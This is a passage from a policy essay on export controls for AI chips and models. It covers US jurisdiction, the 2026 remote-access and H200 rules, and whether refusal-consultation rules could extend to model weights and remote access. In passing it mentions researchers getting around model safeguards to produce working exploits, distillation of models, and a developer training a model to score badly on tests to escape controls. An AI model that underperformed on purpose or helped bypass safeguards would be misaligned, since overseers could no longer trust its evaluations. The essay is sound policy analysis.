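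### How American jurisdiction replaced consultation

The United States has managed without a consultation rule because it can usually stop foreign sales itself. Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and many go to buyers elsewhere in Asia without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still subjects them to American export controls. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the rule covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant with major equipment that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can reach most leading accelerators, including those designed by foreign companies.

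A seller in Taiwan or South Korea must therefore obtain an American licence, whatever its own government thinks of the buyer. Its government can't approve the sale alone, so it can't undercut the United States. This is much quicker than persuading other governments, but those governments can't block American sales in return, and the United States doesn't have to explain a refusal to anyone. In comments on the rule, a company warned BIS that a unilateral approach would alienate allies. BIS replied that it had discussed the controls with allies and would keep reviewing them.

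The arrangement also depends on buyers having no other supplier. BIS said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but that China did not make. That is becoming less true of AI chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes domestic chips as cornering the Chinese market. If the United States refused to supply a data centre in the Gulf, notifying its allies would not stop Huawei from selling accelerators to that data centre. China is not a member of Wassenaar, and a rule for AI chips would not fit the one export control regime it has joined.

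Washington does claim some power over such sales. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them with the help of controlled American technology. A bank or cloud company that does business in the United States has good reason to take the warning seriously, but a Chinese manufacturer already under American restrictions has much less to lose by ignoring it.

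Resale through third countries is a more immediate problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the October 2023 thresholds covered the relevant chips well enough to end most legal workarounds, and that widespread smuggling then replaced them. A smuggler doesn't apply for a licence in the buyer's name, so a licensing officer has no honest application to compare with an earlier refusal. A no-undercut rule can help only indirectly, for example if a refused application has revealed a front company's name.

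A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country, such as Malaysia. It sends its programs and data over the internet and receives a trained model in return. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. It quotes an export lawyer who thought the training might have happened at data centres outside China. The article gives few details about the signs, so it is better evidence of suspicion than of how much computing Chinese companies rent.

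The United States responded in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with controls on physical shipments.

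Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and an operator that already serves them above the threshold has 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

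The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but largely exempts American companies there. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American control system. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar, so they have no regular forum to dispute the American evidence.

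The rule is a serious attempt to close the gap, but Washington can't enforce it alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls do not by themselves verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion or prevent access through the cloud. Washington has to rely on data-centre operators to check their customers, and on local governments to act when the operators don't. Singapore's officials, for example, can inspect a building in Singapore far more easily than American officials can, and they may be more willing to do so if Washington consults them than if it threatens them.

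### When the refusing government changes its mind

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. Three months later it let Nvidia resume sales, Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

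The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but it now reviews them case by case when the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the product. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must list any who are connected with China, Russia and six other places.

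Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

China was also hesitant, and by August it admitted H200s only under its own case-by-case import licences. James reports that each approved company had an American allowance thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside mainland China. Washington was least willing to license chips for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, for which the January rule still presumed refusal.

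Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them. Technopolis News reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries of the H200. The January policy appears to remain in force, since the November changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not alter it, so in early December 2026 an American company could still apply to sell H200s to China. Washington had, however, just tightened its rules on renting similar chips abroad.

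A no-undercut rule assumes that a government that has refused a sale still wants others to refuse it. Suppose such a rule had covered AI chips in 2025. In May, the United States reports denying a sale of H20s to a Chinese company. Japan turns away the same company in June, and the United States approves the sale in July. If Japan had formally refused a licence, Washington would have to consult it first, but could then approve the sale. Under the Australia Group's wording, Japan would still have to consult Washington until Washington formally rescinded its denial.

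A workable rule would require a government that has denied a sale to withdraw the denial, and tell every member, before it approves that sale. The nuclear suppliers' memorandum already lifts a restriction once any member has undercut it, and there is no good reason to treat a reversal by the member that issued the denial differently.

That would still not have been enough for the H200, because the US restricted sales largely through a general policy, which gave companies little reason to apply for licenses. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after the policy changed in January. There would have been few individual denials to share before the change or to withdraw after it. Partners would have needed advance notice of the policy change, which a system built around individual denials doesn't provide.

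The January rule also favoured sales from the United States. BIS would consider H200 exports from the United States to China case by case, but would still presume refusal when a distributor in another country wanted to send China the same chip. The practical justification is that the testing takes place in the United States and resale is hard to monitor. But a foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington was keeping the trade, and the fee, for itself. COCOM's European members had a similar complaint about the United States.

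### Two thousand accelerators, then fifteen hundred

This hypothetical example uses real chips. State A refuses to let a manufacturer ship 2,000 MI325X chips to Halden Compute, a data-centre operator in a country outside the regimes, because it suspects that Halden works for a foreign military. A distributor called Merrow Supply then asks a manufacturer in State B for 1,500 H200s and names Halden as the end-user. Both chips would actually need American licences, but the example assumes that A and B each have full authority over their own exports.

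Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the speeds and memory bandwidths. Multiplying each speed by 16 bits gives the TPP.

| | Refused by A | Requested in B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | AMD MI325X | Nvidia H200 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,300 | 989.5 |
| TPP per chip | 20,800 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Number of chips | 2,000 | 1,500 |
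| Total TPP | 41.6 million | 23.7 million |
| Consignee | Halden Compute | Merrow Supply |
| End-user | Halden Compute | Halden Compute |

Each H200 has 24% less processing performance than an MI325X, and the new order provides 57% of the total performance that A refused. Halden could make up the rest by ordering 1,128 more H200s from a third supplier.

Under the Australia Group's definition, an official could call the two chips similar, since both train large AI models and the difference between them is smaller than in many upgrades. The smaller quantity doesn't matter. But the consignee is now Merrow, so the sale does not match the one A denied, and B can approve it without consulting A.

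The EU's definition probably does not cover the sale either. Halden would count as the end-user despite the distributor, but a 24% difference is probably too large for the EU's stricter technical test. The buyer can therefore avoid the Australia Group's test by adding a distributor and the EU's test by changing the model.

Wassenaar's text does not require B to do anything. If the manufacturers ship loose chips, no entry covers their AI performance. If A's manufacturer had installed its chips in 250 eight-chip servers powerful enough to fall under the older computer entry, the refusal would appear only in A's half-yearly report, which wouldn't name Halden.

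Suppose members moved AI chips to the Sensitive List, so that B had to give notice within 60 days of its approval. If Merrow's chips were in stock, they could leave B on day 5 and be running by day 15, but A might not receive the notice until day 60. In those 45 days, 1,500 H200s running at 40% of their advertised speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around seven times as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. Halden could have trained a useful model and copied it elsewhere before A received the notice.

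As with the underwater sensors, the delay would matter less if Merrow had to wait months for delivery, which might happen when chips are scarce. The same notice would be almost useless for rented chips, since an operator can give a customer access within minutes of signing a contract.

### The supercomputer arrangement between the United States and Japan

Governments have coordinated exports of powerful computers before. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers. The two governments agreed to coordinate their exports and revised the arrangement in 1991. They used a common performance threshold (195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991) and required many foreign buyers to accept safeguards, such as limits on who could use a machine and records of what it ran.

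The two countries were commercial rivals, and Washington was complaining that Japanese public bodies would not buy American supercomputers, but the governments still cooperated on exports. Having only two suppliers must have made this much easier, because neither had to worry that a third might take the order. The machines were also large, expensive and few in number, so officials could track each one to a particular building. AI chips are harder to track because each one fits in a suitcase and a large data centre contains tens of thousands of them.

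The arrangement is also a model for rented computing. Its safeguards dealt with who used a machine after delivery, which the November 2026 rule also tries to control. But it mainly coordinated the two governments' policies in advance, so it is weaker evidence that consulting about individual refusals works.

Its threshold also became outdated quickly. The two governments raised it to 1,500 in 1994, and by the late 1990s ordinary desktop processors exceeded the 1991 figure. By 2006 American agencies had concluded that the measure could not account for changes in computer design. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure did not distinguish specialised machines from systems built from cheap, widely available processors. Its replacement was adjusted peak performance, which now does not capture the B300 server.

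### What a rule for chips would need

A chip rule would need a broader matching test than any existing one. It could treat two orders as a match if both involve chips above an agreed TPP, whatever the model, and share a consignee, end-user or parent company. To cover rented computing, it would also have to treat a data centre's large customers as end-users. Under this test, B would have to consult A about Merrow's order, because Halden appears in both applications and both chips are far above any likely threshold.

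The rule would also need a minimum quantity, or officials would spend their time on small orders for university laboratories. The draft treaty sets its limit for a cluster of chips at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a total TPP of about 253,000. The American threshold for rented computing is about 47 times as high. The treaty's limit would catch more front companies but also far more ordinary businesses, so members would probably want to start closer to the American threshold.

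Buyers could get around any minimum by splitting their orders. Four orders of 400 H200s, each placed in a different member state, would each have a TPP of about 6.3 million and fall below a limit of 12 million, though their total would be 25.3 million. To detect this, members would have to add up a buyer's approved orders as well as its denied ones, and most regimes don't share approvals. The data may not be hard to collect, since CustomsMobile shows that American applicants already have to state the total TPP of the chips they want to export. Sharing it would be harder, because foreign governments would learn how much American companies were selling and to whom.

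Consultation would have to come before approval, since 60 days is too long for goods in stock. Members could report refusals within five working days and adopt the EU's limit of ten working days for a reply. Two or three weeks is a small delay for a data centre that takes a year or more to build. An operator that rents out computing would have to wait for the answer before giving the customer access, which would be a heavier burden because it sells by the hour.

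Membership is the most difficult part. The United States and Taiwan would have to belong because they design and make the chips, and South Korea because its companies make much of the memory inside them. Taiwan is in none of the four regimes, so a new group would need a way to include it without requiring members to recognise it as a state. The group would also need countries that host data centres or resell chips, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia showed some willingness in July 2025, when it introduced permits for exports of American AI chips. The United States could offer such countries easier licensing in return for sharing their licence refusals, much as it uses a 2024 licence exception to reward allies for adopting matching controls.

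If China joined the group, the other members would be sending their refusals to the government they most often suspect. A group of suppliers and hosts without China is more realistic. Its members could still consult about American, Taiwanese and Korean products, but a buyer they refused could turn to Huawei, so the group would become less valuable as Chinese accelerators improved.

The American government may see little reason to join. The foreign direct product rule already lets it block other countries' exports of chips made with American technology. A consultation rule would also entitle other members to question its decisions. Malaysia, for example, could ask why the United States had licensed 100,000 chips for a Chinese company that Malaysia had turned away. The best argument for joining is that other countries are trying to replace the technology that gives the United States this power,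 and it could get better terms for an agreement now than after they succeed.

The money at stake would also strain any agreement. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Most of the countries that host these data centres don't see China's use of AI as a threat to them, so they would bear much of the commercial cost for a security benefit that goes mainly to others. In the earlier two-supplier model, a government in that position gains by selling even if it believes everything its partner tells it.

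A fixed TPP limit also restricts less of what governments care about as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges this criticism but still considers thresholds workable, because training a model that is powerful by the standards of its time will probably continue to require data centres. This defence is reasonable if members keep revising the limit. Wassenaar's consensus rule would let Russia block each revision, so a chip group would do better to let a technical committee change the limit every year unless a majority of members objected.

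## Applying the procedure to AI models

A trained AI model is a file, and most of its users never receive it. They send questions to a computer the developer controls and get answers back. Regime members designed the consultation procedure for goods that leave one country for a named buyer in another, but people abroad can use a model without a delivery, and sometimes without a buyer.

### Software, know-how and the public domain

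All four regimes control software and technology as well as goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This includes blueprints and manuals as well as training and consulting. The group defines software as one or more programs recorded in a tangible medium.

Emailing a controlled file, which officials call an intangible transfer, is an export just as posting a disk is. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes best practices for these transfers and separately advises governments to require companies to secure the controlled data they store or send. Under EU law, making a controlled file available for someone abroad to download is also an export.

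Model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model, don't fit the definition of software or technology well. Software consists of programs, which are sequences of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. Weights count as technology only if someone needs them to develop, produce or use a listed item. The weights of a model trained specifically to design gas centrifuges might qualify. Those of a general-purpose model probably would not, so members would have to agree to add an entry to the control list before they had to report refusing to supply one.

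Even a new entry would normally exclude published weights. The nuclear suppliers' controls do not apply to anything "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. Wassenaar has nearly the same exemption. Both are sensible, because refusing a buyer a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

The exemption now covers very capable models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If a licensing office denied a company permission to send this model to a foreign laboratory, the laboratory could download it the same day.

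Some developers publish weights on terms that forbid certain uses or require very large companies to ask permission. An official could argue that such terms restrict dissemination, so the weights are not in the public domain. That argument might succeed in court, but it would not recover copies already downloaded.

A developer may need a licence to publish weights, since a file isn't in the public domain until someone puts it there. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. It granted the licence. A government could treat listed weights the same way, although the United States would face a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing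 system should protect speech regardless.

### The geospatial software offered to Wassenaar

The first American attempt to control AI software followed the route that could have led to a shared rule. In January 2020 BIS began to require a licence for certain software that trains a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data. Wolf, Emme and Monjay, in *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports*, call it the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software. It applied to every country except Canada, but only to software that did all of the following:

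- let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface
- adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network to detect the object
- used the trained network to find the object in other images.

BIS put the software in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control quickly. To limit how long such national controls last, American rules require the government to propose each one to the relevant regime. If the members have not agreed to adopt the control after three years, BIS must drop it or decide that national security justifies keeping it unilaterally.

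Those three years ended in January 2023. In December 2021 Wassenaar members had added certain chip materials and chip-design software to the control list, but apparently not the geospatial software. Published summaries of the plenaries from 2022 to 2025 don't mention that software. The proposal therefore seems to have failed, though outsiders don't know who objected or why.

The wording may have been part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that American rules did not define "geospatial", a term some might take to include data from a car's sensors. The entry also named one design, the deep convolutional neural network. Researchers had developed strong alternatives for image recognition by the end of 2022, so a company could have avoided the control by using a newer method.

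### Entry 4E091 and its withdrawal

The next control applied to models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the US control list in January 2025. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of their advertised speed, the 1,500 H200 chips in the earlier example would need more than five years to perform that many operations.

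The rule required a licence for every destination. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would refuse licences by default, except for listed allies such as Australia and Canada. BIS argued that storing advanced models abroad increased the risk of theft, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country.

Published weights were exempt. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if they exceeded the threshold. This sensibly avoided restricting American companies when foreign buyers could get something better for free. It also meant that a foreign developer could end controls on an American company's older models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

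The control never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

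The November rule added no replacement entry for model weights. The EU's 2025 additions cover equipment, chips and materials but not AI models. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, including recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, but Moonshot's release shows that Chinese companies can still publish leading models. So none of these three systems seems to have a general export control on model weights that another government could match.

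### Eighteen days of licensing access

In 2026 the United States briefly went further and required a licence to use a model remotely. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This included foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

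According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could reportedly get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

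The legal basis was weak. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights, design or code, so it is hard to argue that the developer has released them.

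The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. But American rules already treat a comparable case differently. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as an export. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the requirement a week later.

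The letter also gave other governments nothing to match, because it named two products instead of setting a technical threshold and covered almost every foreigner instead of particular buyers. If a British developer had offered an equally capable model to a customer whom Anthropic had just cut off, British officials could not have identified a refused item of the same kind or a licence that the US government had denied to that customer.

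Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead set technical limits for such models in the 0Y521 category, which it used for the geospatial software. That would be much better for consultation, because the United States would have to propose the entry to a regime. In Wassenaar, though, the entry would need Russia's consent.

### Four ways to supply a model

A developer can hand over a model's weights, publish them, let customers use the model remotely or help someone else train a model. The table shows how the consultation procedure applies to each, as the rules stood in early December 2026.

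| Act | Is there a licence to deny? | Is there a consignee to match? | Is there time to consult before the act is irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over weights | No dedicated entry since the US removed 4E091 | Yes, the recipient | Yes, but only before the transfer |
| Publishing weights | Usually not | No, anyone can download them | Only if a government learns of the plan |
| Giving remote access | Doubtful, and no longer required for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, if the customer uses its real name | Partly, because the developer can end access but can't recall answers |
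| Helping someone train a model | Only for some of the chips involved | Yes, the customer and its parent company | Usually, because training takes weeks or months |

Handing over weights is closest to an ordinary export. One company sends a file to another, usually after negotiating a contract, so two governments would have time to talk. Wassenaar's rule of reporting an undercut afterwards would be useless, however, because the notice can take 60 days. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes.

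The nuclear suppliers ask buyers to promise not to misuse an item "or any replica thereof". A supplier of model weights could ask for the same promise, but nobody can prove that a buyer has kept no second copy of the weights. With a machine tool, an inspector can check that it is still in the right factory.

Publishing a model's weights removes the buyer from the procedure. If a member lets a developer publish a model, it in effect undercuts every earlier refusal of an equivalent one, because all the refused buyers can download it, though no regime's rules would count this as an undercut. Members could only consult about the release itself, before it happens, and they would be judging the item and not the customer, much as the missile regime does with complete rockets. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the same difficulty,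 that developers lose control once they publish, and argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Remote access is the only one of the four that a developer can largely undo. If country A reports a refusal a week after a company in country B has opened an account for the same customer, B can still have the account closed, so late notice is of some use, as it would not be if the company had sent the customer a file. Late notice helps less when a few answers are enough to cause harm, since a customer looking for a way into one network may need access for only an afternoon.

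A refused customer may also return under another name. Opening an account is much easier than setting up a company to receive a fermenter, and a group that wants to distil a model can spread its questions over hundreds of accounts. Matching these accounts to a refused customer would have to rely on payment details, network addresses and patterns of use, which the developer has but the licensing office does not.

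One legal theory would treat each answer from an AI model as a possible export. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose idea the Harvard Law Review essay discusses, suggests that an answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. If a model explained how to make a listed centrifuge part, existing nuclear controls might then apply. But the model produces the answer in seconds, so no official could consult anyone before the user received it.

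Governments have the most time to act when someone is helping a customer train a model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 H200s running at 40% of their advertised speed, so a government that discovered a problem in the third week could still ask the data centre's host to stop the work. The November rule on rented chips creates a licence that a government can deny, but the licence covers the chips, which avoids the question of whether access is an export.

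The Bureau of Industry and Security's withdrawn 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* also tried to control exports of models. It warned cloud companies about helping most foreign-owned customers to train a model covered by 4E091. The companies were to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Engineers can also help train a model by giving advice, without supplying chips. The nuclear suppliers' definition of technology includes instruction and consulting, so a regime that listed AI models could cover such advice, but no regime lists them.

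### Is a copy the same item?

The Australia Group's test for equipment, "the same or similar specifications and performance", is difficult to apply to models because one model can match another in specifications but not performance, or the reverse. Suppose country A refuses to let a developer send a model to Tarn Analytics, a fictional company. Companies in country B then each apply to send Tarn one of three other models. The first is a fine-tuned copy, made by briefly training the original further. The second is a smaller model distilled from the original's answers, and the third is a rival that another company developed independently.

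| | Refused model | Fine-tuned copy | Distilled copy | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70 billion | 600 billion |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.01 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Score on a hacking test, out of 100 | 80 | 88 | 72 | 79 |
| Similar specifications? | | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Similar performance? | | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Match? | | Yes | No | Arguably |

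The fine-tuned copy matches, although it is more dangerous than the original. But this depends on which operations the officer counts. The fine-tuning took only 10²⁴ operations, so if B counted just those, the copy would fall far below the 4E091 threshold and might not need a licence.

The distilled copy falls outside the test even though it retains most of the original's skill. It has 7% of the original's weights and took less than 1% of the computing. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The proxy works fairly well for models trained from scratch in the same year but badly for distilled ones, because the count leaves out the computing used to train the model whose answers they learned from.

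Members could instead match models by descent, treating anything made from a refused model's weights or answers as the same item. The nuclear suppliers' word "replica" suggests a similar approach. The rule would catch both copies, but B's officials would need to know how the developer had trained its model, and the developer might not want to tell them. The rule would also miss the rival, which would be just as useful to Tarn.

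Comparing performance is the better test. Members could agree on a few dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and treat two models as a match if both score above a set level. But a model's score, unlike a chip's speed, depends on the tools and time the tester allows, and a developer that wanted to avoid the control could train its model to do badly, so members would need government testers they all trusted.

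### Whether to adapt the rule

The main argument for adapting the rule is that few companies make the best models, and they can see who uses them. If three developers in three countries each have a 0.1 probability of wrongly accepting a dangerous customer, a customer who tries all three will be accepted by at least one 27% of the time. If the others learn of the first refusal and their error rate drops to 0.01, that falls to about 12%. A shared list of refused customers would also need few new arrangements, since Wassenaar's best practices already let members exchange information about consignees and end-users of concern.

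For remote access, a list of refused customers would have to come largely from developers, because they turn customers away without any government refusing a licence. Developers would need legal permission to share names with competitors, and customers would need a way to correct mistakes. A security researcher who tests attacks can look much like a criminal, and a mistaken entry would cut that person off from every leading model.

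Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government doesn't need to consult anyone abroad before asking them to compare which customers they have refused. This makes the concentration of developers a weaker argument for an international rule than it seems. An agreement between governments becomes more useful as companies in other countries catch up, or when American companies keep copies of their models in foreign data centres.

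The most serious objection is that some suppliers will be outside the agreement. In the example with three developers, one published model of similar ability raises the dangerous customer's chance of success to 100%, however well the three cooperate. Cody (2026) similarly argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That was probably one reason officials reversed the restriction, but Anthropic's new safeguards also gave them grounds to do so.

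Models also lose their lead quickly. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by nine months, refusing to supply a closed model denies a buyer that level of capability for nine months at most. But under Wassenaar's undercut rule, the refusal would count for three years. A rule for models would need an exemption like the one in 4E091, so that a refusal lapses as soon as anyone releases an open-weight model at least as capable.

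No version of the rule would stop theft, because thieves don't ask anyone for access. Within these limits, remote access to the strongest closed models is the best candidate for the rule. The developer keeps the weights, can identify at least some customers and can still act on a warning that arrives late. Governments would first have to agree that access needs a licence or, without that requirement, ask developers to report the customers they refuse.
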